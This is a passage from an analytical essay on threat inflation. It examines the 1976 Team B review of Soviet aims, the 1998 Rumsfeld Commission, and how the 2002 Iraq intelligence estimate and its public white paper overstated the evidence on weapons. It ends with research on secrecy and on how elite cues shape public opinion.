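Of the three B teams, one studied missile accuracy, one air defence and one Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, and "Team B" now usually means his panel. It first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), and had twelve weeks to study the evidence and write its report. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; Paul Nitze, a veteran official; and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control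 and Disarmament Agency.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers "deliberately selected" the team's members from analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team's task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated.

Capable people can make a good case for some false claims. The selection also made the panel's agreement uninformative. Suppose that 20 out of 100 qualified experts think the estimates are too mild. Ten people chosen from those 20 will always agree on this, whatever the other 80 think. Ten people drawn at random from all 100 would all hold that view only about once in 94 million draws, so their agreement would be a strong sign that the view was common.

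The Senate committee concluded that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, who complained that the panel's members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sat on the committee, defended the choice in a separate statement. He argued that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had gone wrong, and that people who had disagreed with those estimates were the obvious ones to ask. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for asking sceptics to criticise an estimate, but Team B also wrote its own account of Soviet aims, and nobody had appointed a panel to criticise that account.

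The agencies challenged Team B's judgment of Soviet intentions, but they sent fairly junior specialists to debate some of the best-known names in the field. According to the committee, there was little give-and-take on the broad issues, while the two technical panels had a useful exchange with the agencies. Technical questions are easier to argue productively because both sides can usually agree on what evidence would settle them.

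### The charge of mirror-imaging

Team B's main complaint about the estimates was "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they believed nuclear weapons were useful only to deter an attack. Team B claimed the estimators attributed the same belief to Soviet leaders and expected them to be content once they could reliably retaliate.

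Team B blamed this partly on how the agencies collected evidence. Satellites and listening posts recorded weapons, while human sources inside the Soviet Union were scarce and often suspect. Analysts therefore knew a great deal about each missile but little about the thinking behind it. They still had to judge Soviet aims, because a count of missiles means little without some idea of their purpose. An analyst who never states an assumption about that purpose will still make one, and will tend to base it on American values.

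Much of this criticism was sound. In February 1977 intelligence staff reviewed the estimates made since 1960. Their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), found the charge of mirror-imaging "sustained". Soviet strategists had shown some interest in the American doctrine under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, but the estimators kept assuming that rough equality in missiles would satisfy Moscow. The agencies had few experts on Soviet affairs, and those experts rarely had time to study Soviet military writing in depth.

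The reviewers rejected some of Team B's examples. The estimators had discussed how Soviet and American approaches to anti-submarine warfare differed, and their analysis had led them to a milder conclusion than Team B's. The reviewers also did not accept that the estimators had played down the threat to suit government policy. They most harshly criticized Team B's own view of Soviet aims, which they called "asserted, not documented".

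### From words and weapons to aims

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union sought world hegemony, wanted the greatest nuclear superiority it could get, and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel did not try to estimate the Soviets' chances of success, and acknowledged that Soviet policy faced many difficulties. But the panel thought that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough for "direct military challenges to Western vital interests".

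Team B drew some of its evidence from Soviet doctrine. It argued that in a dictatorship, speeches and official writings serve as instructions, so leaders cannot safely tell their own people things they do not mean. When Soviet officials said something milder to Westerners in private, the panel assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but an analyst who applies both will treat threatening statements as sincere and discount reassuring ones.

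Moscow had usually backed down from confrontations with the United States, which Team B attributed to temporary military weakness. It interpreted Soviet interest in arms control as a way of competing more effectively. Both interpretations may have been true, but if caution and negotiation were each consistent with a drive for domination, hardly anything Moscow did short of disarming could have counted as evidence against that theory.

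The rest of the evidence came from what the Soviet Union was building: missiles, ships, shelters, and more than 700 military facilities hardened against nuclear attack. Team B said that the estimators looked at each programme in isolation and missed the cumulative effect. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how the programmes are related. Suppose an aggressive government has a 90% chance of building shelters and a frightened one an 80% chance. An analyst who starts at even odds and learns of the shelters should raise the probability that the government is aggressive only to 53%. Ten programmes like this would raise it to 76% if each were an independent clue. If all ten follow from one decision to prepare seriously for war, which either government might make, they amount to a single clue and the probability stays near 53%.

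Team B wrote that the Soviet military effort had no peacetime parallel in the twentieth century except Nazi rearmament. Garthoff points out in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, and that the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. Garthoff, a former State Department official, was not neutral, and Team B was also counting tanks, ships and civil defence. Still, the United States had mainly been trying to deter an attack, so a Soviet nuclear build-up of similar size was weak evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to win a war.

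### The submarine detector that nobody had found

Since 1971 the NIEs had said the Soviet navy would be unable to find enough American missile submarines in the open ocean to threaten the force as a whole. Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. The Soviet navy was behind in that technology, and from the mid-1960s it had put great effort into other methods, such as sensing a submarine's magnetism or the wake it leaves. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of success within ten years.

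Team B objected that this was too confident, given how large the Soviet programme was and how poorly Americans understood some of the science. That was a fair point, but the panel went further. It wrote that the absence of a deployed system after so much investment was "difficult to understand", and that the implication "could be" that the Soviets had already deployed some non-acoustic detectors and would soon deploy more.

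This passage fails Kaufmann's test for circular logic. The panel expected a working detector because it believed that such a large effort must have succeeded by then. The absence of a detector was evidence against that belief, but Team B kept the belief and used it to explain why nobody had seen one.

An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that the Soviet navy has a working detector, and thinks American intelligence would have a 50% chance of noticing it. If American intelligence finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 18%. If the detector is so easy to hide that the chance of noticing it is only 10%, the probability should fall to about 28%. Finding nothing may be very weak evidence against the detector, but it cannot make the detector more likely.

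The threat to American submarines never arose, but the panel had hedged. It wrote "could be", and recommended that neutral scientists review all the evidence because nobody could yet forecast the result. A sensor on a ship or an aircraft is also much easier to hide than a missile base, so finding nothing meant less in 1976 than it had in 1960. Garthoff is a little unfair in writing that Team B found it ominous that there was no intelligence on Soviet development of such methods. The panel said there was a good deal of intelligence on the research, though nobody had seen a finished system.

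### A forecast used as evidence

Team B also assessed the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Most of the agencies' analysts thought it was mainly for targets in Europe and China, and the panel listed the evidence for their view: few tanker aircraft, little practice at refuelling in the air, short training flights and bases poorly placed for reaching America. But every Backfire seen by then had a refuelling probe, so the bomber could reach the United States if the Soviet Union chose to use it that way.

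Team B inferred what the Backfire bomber was for, and not just what it could do, from a forecast of how many would be built. The Soviet Union had just over 20, and the panel expected perhaps 500 by early 1984. It argued that so many, added to a shorter-range bomber already in production, would "appear excessive" for Europe and China alone. This argument relied on bombers that did not yet exist, and it was much weaker by 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235, fewer than half the forecast.

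The table lists the Backfire forecast alongside other claims in the report. The later findings come from Garthoff's retrospective, which the CIA published and which draws heavily on the agency's 1989 internal review.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-20, a medium-range mobile missile | Could gain a third stage and reach the United States | The Soviets converted none |
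| Finding American submarines | Might already have some working non-acoustic systems | The threat did not arise |
| Civil defence | On course to hold deaths and injuries to an acceptable level; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | About 40 million even with full shelter and evacuation, by a CIA estimate of 1980 |
| Military spending | Competition from the civilian economy did not limit strategic forces | Growth of about 2% a year from 1976, with weapons purchases almost flat |

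The SS-20 entry describes what the Soviet Union could do, and it may have been correct even though no conversion took place. Team B's mistake was to treat the possibility as a sign of Soviet plans. Team B was right about past Soviet military spending, which new evidence in 1976 had shown the agencies were underestimating by about half.

Missile accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land very close to a concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, and many people feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy them in a surprise attack. Garthoff reports that Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two newest Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The agencies then made a similar mistake. They had underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, but after test flights in late 1977 and early 1978 seemed to go very well,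 they raised their estimates too far. They had discovered the error by 1983, and soon afterwards they changed their estimate of when the silos would become vulnerable to the early 1990s, ten years later than before.

Team B urged the agencies to be more pessimistic when some of their forecasts were already too pessimistic. The 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. In 1975 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to replace 94% of its old heavy bombers within ten years, but it replaced about 15%.

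The record is less clear on Soviet aims. Garthoff sees no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win a nuclear war, but concedes that nobody can fully settle the question. He notes that Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament ten years after the report. Those proposals show that Team B's forecast was wrong, but they are weak evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev's government wanted in 1976.

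### The Senate's verdict on procedure

The Senate committee thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and wanted it to continue, with panels that represented a broad range of opinion. It also criticized the agencies and whoever had leaked Team B's conclusions to the press in "garbled and one-sided form". The New York Times had reported that the exercise turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The committee called this incorrect, and Garthoff agrees that the direct effect was small.

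The committee did not try to judge whose view of the Soviet Union was correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that no one can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. In a way he was right, since a panel's balance does not determine whether its conclusions are true. But the Senate had no way to establish Soviet intentions in 1978, while it could show that the organisers had picked a panel with only one point of view. That was a good reason to give the panel's agreement little weight.

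Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He saw value in worst-case analysis, but wanted the Director of Central Intelligence to accompany any list of what an adversary might do with a best judgement of what was likely to happen.

### Team B's defenders

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, argued that American scientists had persuaded the government that the only rational use of nuclear weapons was deterrence. In his account, the scientists assumed that their Soviet colleagues agreed, and those colleagues told them so at friendly conferences. Meanwhile, Soviet officers were explaining to each other in censored military journals how nuclear weapons could win a war. Pipes considered the journals the better guide to Soviet intentions because the censors allowed only the official position.

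The journals are good evidence that Soviet officers planned to win a nuclear war if one came, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders wanted one or would take greater risks because of those plans. Pipes opens his essay with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defence, that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Few Americans would have accepted that remark as proof that the United States was bent on conquest. Pipes also quotes Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, who warned in 1975 that missiles with several warheads would make a first strike attractive, but said that this was true for "either side".

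A more recent defence came in 2025, when the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) reprinted parts of the report. In a short preface, NIPP credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging and some of the other faults still affect American assessments of adversaries. That is plausible, since the CIA's own reviewers upheld the mirror-imaging charge, but the preface gives no present-day example. The reprint also omits the sentence about selecting members for their sombre views. Readers need that sentence to judge the rest, because a panel chosen to correct one bias can easily introduce another.

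### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1998 another outside panel, a nine-member commission set up by Congress, challenged an intelligence estimate about missiles. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, had been Ford's defence secretary during the Team B exercise. The report was unanimous, even though the members included both Wolfowitz, who had served on Team B, and Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence.

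A 1995 NIE forecast that over the next 15 years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the mainland United States. The Rumsfeld Commission reported that North Korea and Iran could each have one within about five years of deciding to build it, and that the United States might not know when they had decided. Unlike the NIE, the commission described what was possible, as the agencies had in December 1957. It stated plainly that the five years began with a decision to build, but anyone who left out that condition turned its finding into a forecast.

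The following month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and although the last stage failed, the commission looked prescient. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 19 years after the report. The commission never said when North Korea would decide to build such a missile, so the delay does not prove the forecast wrong. The forecast would have been just as hard to refute if North Korea had never built one.

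## How secret evidence shaped the case against Iraq

In September 2002 Congress was preparing to vote on a war with Iraq, but the intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. Between 9 and 17 September, four senators asked for one. The agencies issued a classified estimate on 1 October. Three days later George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. It was the only version the public could read until July 2003.

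Most of what is known about how the two documents differ comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The committee had a Republican chairman, and its staff interviewed more than 200 people.

### Three weeks' work

The officer in charge of the estimate saved time by assembling the draft from papers the agencies had already written. Analysts met on 25 September to review it. An analyst from the State Department's intelligence bureau told the committee he had never seen an estimate coordinated in this way. The bureau's objection to a claim about African uranium was accidentally placed in the section on aluminium tubes. A CIA analyst later wished somebody had qualified the statement that Iraq was "vigorously" trying to buy uranium. But most of the analysts thought more time would not have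 changed their main judgements, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the serious errors.

The estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. It also said that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft, probably to spread biological agents.

Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, whose nuclear scientists were the government's leading specialists on the subject, thought Iraq was restarting one but that the aluminium tubes it was buying were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence, the government's leading specialist on unmanned aircraft, thought Iraq's were mainly for reconnaissance.

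### What changed in the white paper

A White House committee had asked for a white paper in May, months before the senators asked for an estimate. By September the paper's drafters thought their summary was weak, so they replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's key judgements. The table shows four of these judgements.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
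| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information" on the stockpile; probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" some agents, which it could deliver by missile, sprayer or covert operatives | "Iraq has" some agents, which it could deliver in the same ways, "potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological agents; the Air Force disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think they are probably for biological agents; no footnote |
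| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme; the Energy Department thinks the tubes are probably not part of it | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for enriching uranium, but "some" think they are probably for conventional weapons |

Removing "we judge" turned the agencies' opinion about biological weapons into a statement of fact. The intelligence officer responsible for the white paper said he had told the drafters to avoid "we" because he did not know whether the agencies would be named as its authors. He called the change purely stylistic. But his explanation does not account for the loss of the agencies' doubt. Their 1998 white paper on Iraq's weapons used "we" only once and still contained phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The drafters could also have admitted how little they knew about the chemical stockpile without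 using "we". In September the Defense Intelligence Agency had told military planners that it lacked reliable information on whether Iraq was making and storing chemical weapons, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

Officials had a better reason for not naming the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story if the tubes were really for a nuclear programme. But Iraq could already read in the white paper that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so leaving out the Energy Department's name mainly kept American readers from learning that the doubters were the nuclear experts.

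Nobody has explained the words about the US homeland. A committee aide said that neither Tenet nor Stuart Cohen, who oversaw the estimate, knew who had added them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The classified estimate did discuss attacks on the United States, but said that Iraq would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. It said Iraq seemed to be holding back for the time being, for fear of strengthening Washington's case for war.

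The white paper left all this out, along with a box giving the agencies' confidence in each judgement. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to tell when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda, as Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller point out in their comparison of the two texts, the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). One of the officers in charge told the Senate committee that publishing these judgements would have meant "telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". The concern is reasonable, but leaving the judgements out meant that Americans considering an invasion did not hear that the agencies thought an invasion was what would make an Iraqi attack on the United States likely.

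Mathews and Miller list some changes that made the white paper less alarming, such as leaving out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, was therefore not quite right to say that the changes all exaggerated the danger. The changes to expressions of doubt were much more one-sided, and made the agencies look more certain and more united than they were.

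### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they can serve as parts for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin-walled cylinder, called a rotor, at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The heavier uranium atoms move outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in lighter ones. Thousands of centrifuges repeat this until the proportion of lighter atoms is high enough for a bomb.

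On 10 April the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department disagreed the next day. It said the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraqi agents were haggling over the price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. In May it found that the tubes fitted another use, making the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets, for which Iraq had bought similar tubes before.

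The CIA answered in July that the tubes matched a centrifuge described by the German engineer Gernot Zippe in the 1950s. The measurements are in the Senate committee's report.

| | Tubes Iraq was trying to buy | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
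| Aluminium alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | A different alloy |

All four properties matched those of the rocket tubes, but only the diameter was close to that of Zippe's rotors. The estimate included a CIA chart that left out the rocket tubes and listed the walls of Zippe's rotors as up to 2.8 mm thick. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said the walls were never more than 1 mm thick.

The CIA's best argument was that Iraq had asked for tubes more precise than rockets usually need. The committee accepted that this was unusual. But Pentagon rocket engineers said the tubes would work perfectly well in rockets, and that inexperienced designers tend to ask for too much precision. In early 2003, international inspectors in Iraq interviewed an engineer on the rocket programme and traced the paperwork. They found that a ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket without major changes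 to its design. Since Iraq already had the other parts, the engineer had tightened the specifications of the tubes.

The other arguments were weaker. The CIA thought $17.50 was a suspiciously high price for a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar one. Iraq had hidden its role as the buyer, but it would have had to hide it for rocket tubes too, and it used front companies even for everyday goods it was allowed to import. The committee also received no reports that Iraq was looking for the tens of thousands of bearings and end caps that so many centrifuges would need.

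All the agencies agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would then need more than 12,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The CIA used worst-case framing by treating a possible use of the tubes as the intended one.

### Who knew about the objections

Secrecy also limited debate inside the government. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA wrote at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. It sent most of them only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not read them and reply. Tenet briefed the president six mornings a week, but he testified that he did not know about the disagreement until mid-September 2002. Until then, the committee concluded, he could have given the president only the CIA's view.

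The estimate relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, which studies foreign armies' weapons, for the claim that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. The center's analyst had not read any of the Energy Department's papers. He also did not know the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was trying to copy and that used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

On 16 September 2002 the CIA gave a team of outside contractors documents on the tubes. The next day the team produced a paper supporting the CIA, without having discussed the documents with any other agency. The CIA later spun some of the tubes at high speed to see whether they could work as rotors, without the Energy Department's help. When the committee's staff asked why, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

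On 13 September 2002 the New York Times reported that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. It quoted an unnamed official as saying that the best nuclear scientists, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Energy Department officials, including the head of Oak Ridge's intelligence office, told the committee that the vast majority of the department's scientists did not support the CIA. But the scientists could not publish their analysis in reply because it was classified.

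The white paper's phrase "most intelligence specialists" was also misleading. In the classified estimate, "most agencies" meant the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, an agency that intercepts messages and another that takes satellite pictures. The last two collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence of every kind. The four agencies that do were split two against two over the tubes. More agencies shared the CIA's view of the nuclear programme as a whole. The Energy Department agreed with it for reasons other than the tubes, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

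The CIA left out the dissents again in December, when it reviewed the declaration Iraq had given the United Nations about its weapons programmes. It called its review a "U.S. analysis" and sent it to the president without showing the draft to the Energy Department or the State Department's intelligence bureau. An Energy Department analyst warned in an email that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and the African uranium.

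On 7 March 2003, 12 days before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for anything but rockets.

### One source for the mobile laboratories

According to the estimate, Iraq also had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Almost all the information on them came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the commission that President Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to investigate the failure, describes how Defense Department officials did not check Curveball's reliability and CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Colin Powell, the secretary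 of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove dubious material from his speech.

The commission noticed a related problem in the president's daily briefings. Reports on the same subject seem to confirm one another even when they all come from one source. Secrecy makes this mistake easy, because a reader who cannot see the sources cannot tell whether five reports came from five people or one.

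### Errors in the estimate and distortions in its release

The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked enough evidence. The Robb-Silberman commission said that the estimate's central assessments were "all wrong". Neither found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, although three Democratic senators disagreed.

The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had hidden weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and concealed a large nuclear programme before 1991. But the suspicion became a presumption, and some analysts then reasoned in a circle, treating evidence against it as a sign of Iraqi deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. In the commission's words, they built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

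Publishing the whole estimate would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Readers would have learned who dissented and how little the agencies knew about the chemical stockpile. But the classified text also stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" without the phrase "we judge", which two CIA analysts told the committee they would have preferred to include. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that John McLaughlin, who became acting director when Tenet left, admitted that the key judgements lacked adequate qualifications, but said that anyone who read the whole estimate would find "ample material for serious debate". That is a fair defence of the estimate, but not of the white paper, whose readers had no access to that material.

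The estimate also cannot explain everything officials said about Iraq. Kerr notes that before the estimate existed, Vice President Dick Cheney had said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate committee left officials' statements for a later report, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the report found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraqi weapons. The report included minority views, so committee members agreed on it less than they did on the findings about the estimate.

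### Choosing what to disclose

A government that holds secret evidence can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it has ten reports on whether a rival has a hidden weapon. Each report has a 60% chance of pointing to a weapon if there is one, and a 40% chance if there is not. Five reports point each way, so they cancel out, and someone who started at even odds should stay there. If the government releases only the five alarming reports, a listener who started at even odds and takes them for the whole file will put the chance of a weapon at 88%.

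Listeners who ask about the other reports learn very little from a government's refusal to discuss them. In ordinary disputes people often treat silence as a bad sign, as when a car buyer asks for the service history, doesn't get it, and assumes the worst. But a government can always say that it is protecting its sources, and sometimes that is true. A critic who has not seen the file cannot say what is missing from it. The marketplace of ideas therefore fails here even if voters are attentive and reporters are diligent.

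The uranium claim shows that outsiders can sometimes check evidence quickly once they have it. Documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq reached American intelligence in October 2002. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts did not examine them carefully enough to notice obvious problems. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush said that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The United States gave copies of the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 4 February, and by 3 March the agency had established that they were forged.

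The government continued to control the evidence after the invasion. In July 2003, during the controversy over the uranium claim, the White House released the estimate's key judgements, including the dissents. By then Saddam Hussein had lost power, so there was less reason to hide American thinking from him. But when the CIA answered a request for the full estimate in June 2004, only 14 of the 93 pages had any text on them, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). The CIA had also tried to black out about half of the Senate committee's report, according to news reports, and settled for 16% after a month of argument.

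### Does secrecy make a claim more convincing?

Secrecy may also make people trust information more. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this in three experiments on foreign policy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending which foreign political candidates to support.

The other two experiments, which the researchers described in the New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, used real government documents. In one, participants read two policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers told them that one of the papers, chosen at random, had once been classified. Most participants thought whichever paper had the classified label was more accurate and better reasoned. In the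 last experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Participants who believed the memo had been secret rated it as more accurate and useful than those who believed it had always been public, and they thought the officials who used it had made a wiser decision.

The main strength of these experiments is their random labelling, which means the difference in ratings cannot come from the documents' contents. Still, governments often classify information because it was hard to get, so a secret label may be a reasonable clue to quality when people know nothing else about a document.

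The experiments also differed from the situation in 2002 because participants could read the documents and judge the arguments, while the public had to trust a summary of evidence it could not see. Secrecy could have had a stronger effect on the public, which had nothing else to go on, or a weaker one, since people may be suspicious of what they cannot check. Old papers about aircraft sales are also less frightening than a warning of attack. The results make it plausible that secrecy helped the case for war, but they cannot show how many people it persuaded.

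Other research has found that secrecy can reduce trust. An accidental fuel tank explosion destroyed the airliner TWA Flight 800 in 1996, but conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. Brendan Nyhan and nine of his students studied belief in this theory in two experiments, each with about 2,500 people (Dartmouth, 2016). Participants who saw official documents with passages apparently blacked out were more likely to believe the theory than those who saw the same documents without the black marks.

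The Iraq white paper of October 2002 had no blacked-out text to show readers where doubts had been removed. The sentences had been rewritten instead, so readers had no reason to suspect that "Iraq has" had once been "We judge that Iraq has".

Unnamed officials can also reveal selected secrets to reporters, as one did about the Oak Ridge scientists. *Unnamed but Reassuring*, a 2024 study with two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, argues that such disclosures can raise support for using force because people infer from them that the operation will succeed.

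### What the public minds about secrecy

Voters might still deter leaders from hiding things by punishing secrecy when they discover it. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) tested how strongly Americans object to secrecy, using three experiments with about 1,000 adults each. Participants read about an invented foreign crisis, such as a revolt against a dictator, in which the United States helped the rebels. Some read that the government had told the public about the operation, and others read that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated their approval from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated it again.

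In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before participants knew the outcome. Once they knew it, secrecy lowered approval by less than 0.2 points, while success raised it by 1.2. Across the three experiments, success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did. People objected most when the government kept the operation secret even though experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. This lowered approval by about 0.9 points before the outcome was known and by more than 0.5 afterwards. Secrecy was not significantly more unpopular when the public opposed the operation.

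Myrick suggests that leaders who expect to succeed may therefore take the risk of deceiving the public. This is a reasonable inference, but the experiments were about secret operations rather than secret evidence. Participants learned that the government had concealed what it was doing. People might be less forgiving if they learned that it had exaggerated its reasons.

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) found that people accept secrecy in diplomacy more readily when it protects sensitive information than when it helps a government avoid criticism at home. Leaving the Energy Department's name out of the white paper could have served either purpose. Officials said they were protecting sensitive information, but readers of the white paper could not judge that explanation because they did not know the department had dissented.

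## How the public and Congress follow leaders on foreign threats

Secrecy kept the public from learning how far the agencies disagreed about Iraq, but members of Congress could read the classified estimate, including its dissents, in the ten days before they voted. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002. Kaufmann found that none of them questioned what officials said about Saddam Hussein's intentions or an Iraqi nuclear threat.

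Elite cueing, in which people adopt the views of leaders they trust, may explain why the public and Congress follow leaders on foreign threats. Few legislators know much about technical subjects such as centrifuges, and most of their constituents know less, so both may rely on those leaders to judge the danger.

### From a leader's words to a poll answer

The best-known account of this process is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues. When asked for an opinion, they form one mostly from whatever ideas come to mind first.

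Zaller called the steps "receive, accept, sample", and *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, sets out the rules behind them. People who follow an issue closely are more likely to hear and understand messages about it. People resist messages that clash with their political loyalties only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster calls, they draw on the ideas they have heard most recently.

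Public support for a war therefore depends heavily on whether leaders disagree. Suppose ten arguments about a possible war reach the news, and people answer a poll according to the first argument they remember. If leaders of both parties back the war, voters get no signal to resist and accept every argument they hear. If the leaders disagree, attentive voters accept all of their own party's arguments but only one in five of the other party's.

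| | Both parties' leaders back the war | Republican leaders for, Democratic leaders against |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in the news | 8 for, 2 against | 5 for, 5 against |
| Attentive Republican accepts | 8 for, 2 against | 5 for, 1 against |
| Attentive Democrat accepts | 8 for, 2 against | 1 for, 5 against |
| **Chance that the Republican supports the war** | **80%** | **83%** |
| **Chance that the Democrat supports the war** | **80%** | **17%** |

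If leaders divide over a war and make five arguments for it and five against, a voter who hears all ten but doesn't notice who made them will accept them all, and has a 50% chance of supporting the war. People who follow politics closely are more likely to notice who made each argument and accept only their own side's, so they divide the most.

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, applied this thinking to war. In 2007 he used data from the Second World War and the Iraq War to challenge what Good Authority, a political science website, describes as the conventional view, that people turn against a war when casualties mount and no end is in sight. In his 2009 book, which MIT Political Science quotes, he accepts that attacks such as Pearl Harbor changed opinion, but attributes most of the movement in support for wars to the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict".

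If Zaller and Berinsky are right, threat inflation should succeed when leaders in both parties endorse the claim, or when one side makes it and the other keeps quiet. It should fail with a large part of the public when leaders openly disagree. Whether the claim is true makes no direct difference, because people who rely on cues from leaders will accept an inflated danger as readily as a real one.

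### How far Iraq fits the prediction

Kaufmann's figures seem at first to fit the idea that the public follows leaders on foreign threats. Support for invading Iraq reached 74% in November 2001, then fell to about 50% by August 2002. The administration began its public campaign for war that month, and by March 2003 support had risen to 66%.

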